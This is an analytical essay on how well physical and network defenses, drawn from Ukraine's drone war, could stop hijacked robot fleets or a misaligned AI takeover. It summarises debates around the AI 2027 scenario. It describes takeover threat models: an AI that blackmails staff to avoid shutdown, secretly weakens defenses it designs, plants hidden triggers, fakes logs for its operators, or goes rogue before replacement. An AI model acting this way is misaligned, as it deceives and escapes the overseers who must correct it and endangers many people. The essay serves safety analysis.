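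Even with separate keys, the maker's servers can usually reach the whole fleet. A maker could limit how many machines its servers command at once. If they could move at most 100 machines at a time, and a person had to approve each batch, commanding 7,000 would take 70 approvals. But limits like this would also slow repairs. An update that went to 10,000 machines a day would take about 67 days to reach 674,000. Makers therefore have to choose which commands to delay. They probably shouldn't delay commands to stop a fleet, although attackers might want to stop one too, especially if it belongs to an army.

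Local control goes further because the machine takes no orders from the internet. An owner can partly achieve this by disconnecting a vacuum from Wi-Fi, as Digital Trends suggested while the Shark flaw was open, but then loses remote control and the maker's automatic fixes. Local control doesn't stop an attacker within Bluetooth range, but it forces them to take over machines one place at a time, unless the attack can spread from robot to robot, as Laflamme says it can on the G1.

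An off switch works only if it cuts power to the motors directly. In the robot dog from the Spanish advisory, an intruder could also send the emergency-stop command over the network. A switch on the robot's body that sends no message avoids this, and industrial robots commonly have one. But someone has to be close enough to press it, so stopping 7,000 hijacked robots would take thousands of people. Cutting power isn't always safe, because a robot dog can fall over and a drone drops out of the sky.

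Limits on force and speed reduce the harm a hijacked robot can do, provided the attacker can't remove them with software. A motor or gearbox that can't go faster is therefore better than a software speed setting. Slowing the 50 kg robot dog from 3 meters per second to 1 cuts its energy from 225 joules to 25, but every trip takes three times as long. Factories already use robot arms with limited force and speed beside people, though many of these arms rely on a safety controller to enforce the limits. Such limits don't prevent harm that takes little force, such as pouring water into a toaster, which is one of the RoboCurve tasks.

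Buying from several suppliers prevents one flaw from disabling the whole fleet. Suppose a company needs 900 robots and each supplier has a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw in a given year.

| Fleet | Chance that some robots are affected | Chance that all 900 are affected | Average number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 robots from one supplier | 5% | 5% | 45 |
| 300 robots from each of three suppliers | 14.3% | 0.0125% | 45 |

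Buying from three suppliers instead of one leaves the average loss the same, but makes small losses more likely and a total loss very rare. That suits an army or a hospital that can work with two-thirds of its robots, but not a company that a single intrusion would ruin. The company would also have to buy three sets of spare parts and train staff on three systems. The calculation assumes that the suppliers' flaws are unrelated, which isn't true if all three use the same AI model or the same cloud service.

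According to Sabouri, protections for communication links are already in use, but most protections against attacks on a robot's sensors or operator are still experimental. From January 20, 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require that control systems not create dangerous situations when someone maliciously interferes with them, according to HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化*. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of most connected products to provide security updates, and its main duties are due to apply from December 2027. Neither law requires the use of several suppliers or limits how many machines one server can command.

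### Taking over the defense

Modern air defenses also use shared software to link their sensors and weapons. An attacker who got into that software could blank the screens, label attacking drones as friendly, or label friendly aircraft as attackers. If the software can also fire the weapons, the attacker could fire them too. Interceptor drones are particularly worrying because defenders keep them near the places they are meant to protect.

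On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, attackers got into the network that the satellite operator Viasat used to manage customers' modems and disabled tens of thousands of them at once with ordinary management commands. Viasat's network wasn't an air defense, but people in Ukraine relied on it. A takeover can also spread from one robot to another. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) studies how one compromised robot can spread unsafe actions through a team controlled by language models.

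Central control has large benefits, though. In Allen's simulation, interceptors did far better when a central planner assigned their targets than when each chased the nearest attacker. A network also passes on warnings from distant sensors and can move interceptors toward a site under heavy attack. If every site worked alone, several crews might fire at the same drone while another got through.

Whether those benefits justify the risk depends on how likely a takeover is. Suppose 500 drones attack, and a central network stops 95 percent of them, separate sites stop 85 percent, and a central network that an attacker has taken over stops none. The last column assumes a 5 percent chance that the attacker takes over the network.

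| Defense | Drones that get through normally | After a takeover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central network | 25 | 500 | 49 |
| Separate sites | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Network whose sites can also work alone | 25 | 75 | 28 |

The central network does better on average than separate sites if the chance of a takeover is below about 10 percent. But a takeover would make the whole network fail at once, and a country that could survive 75 hits a day for months might not survive 500 in one night. Vitalik Buterin favors local control of defenses for a similar reason.

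Sites that use the network but can work without it get most of the benefit at a lower risk. Each site needs its own sensors and weapons, and a crew that can use them without help. At Ukrainian prices, equipping 100 large sites would cost $25 million to $50 million. The crews also have to notice when something is wrong with the network. They would notice a blank screen, but a network that hides one drone in five might look normal until the drones hit something. Connecting a site's own radar or camera directly to the crew's screen lets them compare what it detects with what the network shows.

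Human approval prevents misuse of the weapons only if they physically can't fire without it. Ukraine's turret against fiber-optic drones fires when an operator presses a button. If the button closes the firing circuit, hacked software can aim the gun but can't fire it. If the button only sends a message to the software, hacked software could fire the gun without it. Even a wired button doesn't prevent misuse if the operator approves a false target on the screen, and requiring a person to approve every shot slows the defense against a large attack.

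Defenders could also keep some interceptor drones in crates with their batteries removed, so that nobody can command them. But a crew that needs five minutes to prepare one will be too late to stop the fastest jets unless distant sensors give early warning. A site could therefore keep a few interceptors connected and ready, and store the rest.

Software updates are harder to protect in wartime, because Ukraine has to keep changing its software to match Russia's redesigned drones. Every update gives an attacker a chance to insert malicious code, but while an update is being carefully checked, the old software may miss new drones. Requiring both the supplier and the military to sign each update would make it harder for an attacker to do damage with one stolen key, but would add another delay.

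Ukraine's mix of weapons gives it some protection against takeover, though nobody designed it for that purpose. Its defense includes German-built guns, American fighters, Ukrainian interceptors and crews with machine guns on trucks. An attacker who took over the software that links them could cut off warnings to the crews but could not control the machine guns. A mix of old and new equipment is expensive to maintain and harder to coordinate.

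Different weapons can still depend on one supplier, and that supplier can weaken a defense without anyone hacking it. The speed limit on Starshield terminals, for example, weakened Ukraine's interceptors. A second communications link that uses different equipment and a different company would reduce this dependence. Crews would also have to practice switching to it and working with no link at all, which would weaken the defense during the exercise.

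## Would physical defenses stop a misaligned AI?

A criminal or a government has to obtain drones before attacking with them. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, a misaligned AI does not have to obtain drones itself because two governments build them for it.

In the story, an American company's AI called Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using AI to design new weapons. A Chinese AI makes the same argument about the US in Beijing. Both countries open special economic zones where AI plans production and few regulations apply, and by the end of 2028 these zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the arsenals include insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers unnoticed, and bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones. The two AIs then arrange a peace treaty that replaces them with a joint successor, Consensus-1.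 It secretly pursues a compromise between their goals, and in mid-2030 it releases a dozen diseases in major cities and sends drones after the few survivors, such as people in bunkers.

In *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI releases engineered diseases, then uses drones to kill the survivors. A city with air defenses as good as Kyiv's would still lose nearly everyone to the diseases. But the AI attacks only once it has enough robots, so the robot buildup matters more than the drone attacks at the end.

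### Buterin's argument

Buterin objected in July 2025 that the leading AI in this story gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are, even though medicine cures cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings by then.

Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so with an 18-fold reduction each case would lead to at most one more. But he gives a range of 10 to 20 for the combined effect, and measles would still spread with a 10-fold reduction. An engineered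 disease might also be more contagious than measles.

Attackers may well have the advantage in biology, as one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests. One reason, according to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in a passage quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, is that a disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Filters and lamps avoid part of that problem because, like a concrete shelter, they work without anyone having to react.

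Buterin admits that his measures against disease don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones. He thinks such drones couldn't win suddenly and completely, and that it is easier to see how to defend against them. Radar would help little because it detects objects that small only at short range. But a drone that size can't carry much of a battery, and a building with closed windows and filtered air would probably keep it out.

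He claims only that the risk of partial failure would deter an AI in a strong position, not that people would win such a war. Deterrence would work on an attacker like Consensus-1, because it waits unusually long to be sure of success before it strikes.

But waiting also helps the AI. *AI 2027* estimates that the robot economy could double in about a year without human help, compared with about 20 years for today's economy. After ten years at those rates, the robot economy would be about 1,000 times its original size and the human economy 1.4 times. An attack that was too risky at the start could then be safe for the AI, so deterrence would last only if people also limited what the AI could build.

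### Three conditions

Buterin says his argument depends on three conditions.

For physical defenses to stop a misaligned AI, local authorities have to run physical security, including drone defense, and the leading AI must not control all of them. He thinks governments might all depend on one company, such as Palantir, or might choose locally developed and open-source systems. American law now supports local control by letting local police stop drones, but only with approved equipment, so many cities could end up with the same few products.

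Physical defenses would also fail if the AI could hack every country's or city's defenses at once. Buterin expects defenders to win this contest eventually, because a developer with a very good bug-finding AI can find and fix all the bugs before releasing the software. His evidence, a trend in bug rates compiled by an AI research tool, is weak, and he concedes that he is more optimistic than most experts. Robots are a long way from having bug-free software, and the Robotic Hacking Community's database has confirmed fixes for only half of its robot-specific flaws.

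Finally, physical defenses would fail if the AI controlled information so completely that nobody bothered to defend themselves. Buterin wants people to have AI assistants that run on their own devices, are loyal to them, and warn them about manipulation. He thinks it may be enough for politicians, officials and some programmers to have them.

Kokotajlo replied that in the scenario nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. Eli Lifland, who also worked on *AI 2027*, thought the more important question was whether people could learn to check an AI's loyalty by 2028. A misaligned AI would have to hide the method from them, which might be hard if it were only somewhat smarter than people.

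Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI takeover, doubted that defenses arrive in time. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions when chatbots began causing them. Ukraine's experience partly supports him, since interceptor drones became common more than three years after the first Shaheds struck Kyiv.

### Who would build the defenses?

Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly AI could foil any particular method of attack if a rival company had such an AI and acted quickly, but he doubts that such a company would exist. He imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors during 2028, so that nearly all new technology comes from misaligned AIs.

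Kokotajlo fears that even if a friendly AI existed, it would be too far behind if it lagged the misaligned AI by six months. The stronger AI could find an attack that the defenders hadn't thought of, or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to take longer than that.

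Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up economic growth, answered that a six-month delay seems fine because both the takeover and the rollout of physical infrastructure take years. None of the replies disputed this. How much the delay matters depends on how long the attacker needs to build its army. Ukraine took two years to protect equipment at 22 substations. If defenders start a two-year project six months late and the attacker needs two years, the project will be three-quarters finished when the attack comes. If the attacker needs four years, the defenders will finish 18 months before the attack.

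In the drone war, a lead of a few months has never been decisive. After Russia's jets roughly doubled the share of drones that got past Ukraine's defense, Ukraine partly recovered within about three months. But Russian and Ukrainian engineers work at similar speeds, whereas in *AI 2027* the copies of Agent-5 do a century's worth of thinking in six months.

Buterin raised a similar worry in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. If every AI grows exponentially, he said, their relative power stays the same. But if growth keeps speeding up, a small lead widens. Two AIs that are six months apart and double in ability every year differ by a factor of 1.4. If both come to double every month, the same six-month gap becomes a factor of 64.

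In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, AI safety researcher Abram Demski objected that a superintelligent AI would probably choose a better method than any plan people can come up with, so showing that biological weapons might fail proves little. He added that if the best AIs are all allied, they would also be designing the defenses, and could fail to produce a crucial one or produce a poor version of it.

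Davidson asked whether an AI could withhold that work without anyone noticing, since people might catch it repeatedly missing ideas it should have had and train the behavior away. Kokotajlo thought the AI could easily get away with it by funding many impressive defensive projects and leaving out the few that would stop it. He thought people would never agree that the omissions proved anything. He compared this to OpenAI, which in his view gets away with doing little to prevent concentrated power because there is no consensus that it must do more.

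Davidson then proposed a test in which the company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defenses, separately asks human experts for theirs, and investigates any good idea that the AI missed. He admitted that the company probably would not make that much effort. Kokotajlo repeated that outsiders had never managed to force such changes on OpenAI. Lukas Finnveden, who has written about making deals with AI systems, objected that a company has far more power over its own AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI.

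Kokotajlo conceded the point for a company whose staff all distrusted their AI, but he had been imagining one where the leaders trusted it and a few employees were worried. Davidson still thought employees would insist on the defenses because they don't want to die. Kokotajlo answered that some would conclude the AI was evil but would fail to persuade enough of the others. Their remaining disagreement was mainly about how people inside the company would behave.

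Drone defenses are easier to check than most of the AI's work, because a crew can fly target drones at them. If an AI secretly designed an interceptor to succeed 60 percent of the time instead of 70, testers would need about 350 shots with each version to be reasonably sure of the difference. Ukraine flew 6,300 interceptor sorties in one month, so it could detect the sabotage quickly, but a country at peace might never fire that many shots. Testing also misses an interceptor that works perfectly until it receives a hidden signal, and researchers have already built that kind of trigger into a robot's software.

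### Would several misaligned AIs work together?

Kokotajlo distinguishes between surviving a first strike and winning the war. He agrees that good defenses could prevent a sudden, total victory, and he suspects that a real takeover would be messier than the one in the story. But France would have to defeat an army of robots and drones built in the United States and China, as well as protect its power grid from hacking.

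Finnveden pointed out that Buterin's first condition was meant to prevent a single army of that kind. He didn't think local police could match the national military, but he thought the government might want AI from several companies, so that different military units ran on different AIs. He worried more that all of these AIs might be misaligned and cooperate to overthrow people and share the gains.

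Davidson asked why AIs would cooperate with one another and not with people. One AI that sided with people could expose all the others. People can also make promises more credible by using courts and contracts, while an AI plotting to seize power shows the others that it breaks rules. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought no deal between people and an AI could work, because people could neither enforce it nor trust any tool the AI gave them for checking it.

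Finnveden favored offering deals but thought they would not reliably prevent a takeover. Even if a generous offer would work, he thought there was less than a 50 percent chance that people would make one. Davidson accepted that very capable AIs would eventually manage to make useful deals and that people might well fail to. But he noted that a few people could make an offer, and that an AI that doesn't want ever more resources might accept a small payment. Finnveden replied that a few individuals can't easily give an AI legal rights or lasting bargaining power, though a large sum of bitcoin might satisfy the kind of AI Davidson described.

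Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) gives three reasons to doubt that AIs would keep one another in check. Companies train their AIs in similar ways, so the AIs may go wrong in similar ways. All AIs may derive from only a few base models. And even if only a small share of AIs were misaligned, they could use technologies that favor attackers, so having many good AIs is not always enough.

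He also reports some evidence for the first reason. In a laboratory test, Anthropic's model Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge after learning that it would be shut down. Models from the other leading companies often did the same. This suggests that buying AI from several companies offers less protection than buying radios from several companies, though the test doesn't show that the models would cooperate.

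### One weak domain

otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, ask whether AI that does what its owners intend could hold off AI that is trying to take over. They recommend several imperfect layers of defense that cover one another's gaps. But they warn that the whole system fails if the attacker can win in any one domain that is enough for a takeover, a rule they call the single domain theorem.

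If an AI could attack in five domains and defenders had a 90 percent chance of holding each, they would hold all five only 59 percent of the time. This overstates the danger if winning some of those domains isn't enough to take over. otto.barten and Martin rate biology as strongly favoring attackers, computer security as moderately favoring them, and physical defense as "context dependent", though they call these ratings speculative. Drones alone look unlikely to be decisive, since several hundred a month have been getting past Ukraine's defenses without bringing down its government. In the comments, Seth Herd named nuclear weapons as the biggest risk, and defenses against small drones would not stop a ballistic missile.

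Some argue that a defensive AI has to obey the law, while an attacking one can steal money, hack servers and deceive people. They say a private security AI could do little outside its client's own systems, a police AI could act only after a crime and only in its own country, and an army AI usually could not act against its own country's citizens. If a misaligned AI gained power legally, by persuasion alone, the police would have no grounds to stop it.

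Legal limits do handicap drone defense, but the law can change, as Congress showed when it let local police stop drones. The law limits defenders most in peacetime, before they know an attack has begun. As otto.barten and Martin note, defenders who follow the law also have advantages, including public trust and cooperation from the authorities.

### Who controls production

*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* (2026) points out that the most dangerous physical actions still require several people to cooperate, and that an AI that turned against the people who maintain its hardware would undermine its own survival.

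Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, considers it plausible that within five to ten years a population of AIs could survive and grow without any people (*Self-sufficient AI*, 2026). On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she describes three stages in the automation of an industry. At "adequacy", machines could barely keep producing if all the people left. At "parity", removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. No major industry has reached even adequacy, because production would stop without people.

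Ajeya Cotra thinks AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants, is one of the industries that matter most. Once AI reached supremacy there, she expects every country to depend on a fully automated military, and a takeover would be "trivial" for AIs that wanted one. According to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, a summary of an interview, she expects AI to beat the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. Within another one or two years, it could run chip factories, repairs and mining without human labor. If she is right, Davidson's years of building time would be much shorter, and a six-month lag would use up a quarter to half of that time.

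Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* pairs her with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who believes that AI might never become self-sufficient. They disagree partly about tacit knowledge, the skills that workers have but nobody has written down.

Kokotajlo said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that robot production could start faster if governments converted car factories, as they have converted factories in wartime. Unskilled workers could build the robots while a superintelligent AI coached them by phone. Wartime production can grow very quickly. Ukraine's output of FPV drones doubled roughly every four months between 2022 and 2025, but that growth relied on many workers and on Chinese components, so it is poor evidence for what AI could do without people.

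Ferguson (2026) writes in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that the United States has fallen far behind China in making robots and drones. An AI running an American company could therefore design a drone fleet more easily than it could get one built.

### An AI weaker than the defenders' AI

Nearly everything in the earlier sections applies to a misaligned AI that is weaker than the AI its defenders use. It would have to buy or hack its machines and get people to arm and launch them, so it would face the same limits as a small criminal group, including the chance that a helper reveals the plan. It could avoid recruiting helpers by hijacking machines, so separate keys for each robot and limits on mass commands matter more against this attacker than interceptors do.

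Deterrence may fail against a misaligned AI. otto.barten and Martin quote the philosopher Toby Ord, who says a model that expects to be replaced within months may have to "go rogue as soon as it has any chance of beating us". They expect such an AI would try to cause chaos, for example by attacking power and communications, and then try to gather resources.

An attack like this would be unlikely to end human control of society, but it could still kill many people. Companies keep releasing new models, so defenders might face repeated attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1 percent chance of success, there would be a 39 percent chance that at least one of 50 succeeded.

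### An equally capable AI

The war between Russia and Ukraine is the best available guide to a contest between equals. Neither side's advantage has lasted more than about two years, and Ukraine's government has survived the drones that got past its defenses. The findings about cost, saturation, scale and repair would also apply to such a contest.

Governments and companies already own the factories, so an AI without its own would have fewer drones than they do, however intelligent it was. It also needs electricity and data centers, which people can disconnect or, as Iran did in the Gulf, attack. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 puts off a coup because people could probably still shut it down.

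The main uncertainty is whether the defenders' own AI would stay on their side. Amodei's point about similar training applies most directly here, because two equally capable AIs from the same period were probably trained with similar methods and could be misaligned in similar ways. Ukraine's machine-gun crews and concrete shelters are a useful backup because they don't depend on any AI.

### A stronger AI

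Interception rates don't carry over to an attacker with better technology. Ukraine's interceptor drones stopped few of Russia's jet-powered drones at first, even though Ukrainian crews had expected the switch to jet engines for more than a year. A much smarter attacker could make larger changes without warning.

Defenses that rely on physical limits would hold up better. A concrete wall can stop a small warhead however persuasive the AI is, and the AI still needs time to build and move its drones. But Demski's objection is hard to answer, because these defenses only stop attacks that somebody thought of. The campaign group PauseAI makes the same argument in *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* about technologies that only a superintelligent AI could invent, and concludes that nobody should build such an AI.

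A stronger AI might not need to attack. Agent-5 gains power through ordinary lobbying and good advice, and by the time it has an army, the officials who could stop it depend on it. Physical defenses could help indirectly by making a later betrayal riskier for the AI, but only if someone other than the AI had built them.

Seth Herd thinks that defensive measures like those of otto.barten and Martin work against AI at roughly human level but not against superintelligence, and would therefore provide "months to years of improved safety". That time could be valuable if people used it to learn how to check an AI's goals, but less so if the AI's factories kept growing in the meantime.

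### An AI that already runs the factories or the army

If a misaligned AI commands a country's drones, it also controls the country's interceptors and radars. Leakage and cost-exchange ratios then mean little. The useful earlier findings are about keeping defenses independent: building sites that can work without the network, buying from several suppliers, storing interceptors without batteries, and using weapons that can't fire unless a person closes the circuit.

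As long as armies need human crews to launch drones, those crews are also a protection, because any member could refuse or ask questions. At the crew sizes assumed earlier, launching a million FPV drones in a day would take 400,000 people, or 100,000 if software did most of the work. In Business Today (2026), Amodei warned that a single leader could in theory command 10 million autonomous drones, because drones can't refuse unlawful orders as soldiers can. An AI commanding the drones would have the same advantage.

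No country is close to this yet. Paul Scharre told Rodriguez that AI makes up about 1 percent of the US defense budget, and Ferguson complains that the American military still depends heavily on expensive crewed aircraft, ships and tanks. But DroneXL (2026) reports that SpaceX is competing in a secret Pentagon challenge to build voice-directed autonomous swarms.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that even smaller wars push militaries to give AI systems more access to secret information, more power to issue commands and more freedom to act without approval. Each of these would help a misaligned AI, and the freedom to act without approval would also make its behavior harder to notice. The paper allows that AI could strengthen oversight if militaries use it to assist human supervisors rather than replace them.

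An AI system can also deceive its supervisors. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a hypothetical nuclear command system that shows its operators perfect logs and confirmations while working toward a launch. An operator who sees only the system's own screen could not detect this, which is another reason to connect a site's own radar directly to its crew.

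Kokotajlo agrees that the United States could build its robot army to survive all of one company's AIs turning out to be misaligned. He predicts that it won't, because the precautions would slow it down in its competition with China, officials would already have decided that the AI was safe, and the AI would lobby against the precautions. The first of these pressures exists today. Ukraine adopted self-steering interceptors within about two years of its first competition for them, while its officials were still investigating the prices of its concrete shelters.
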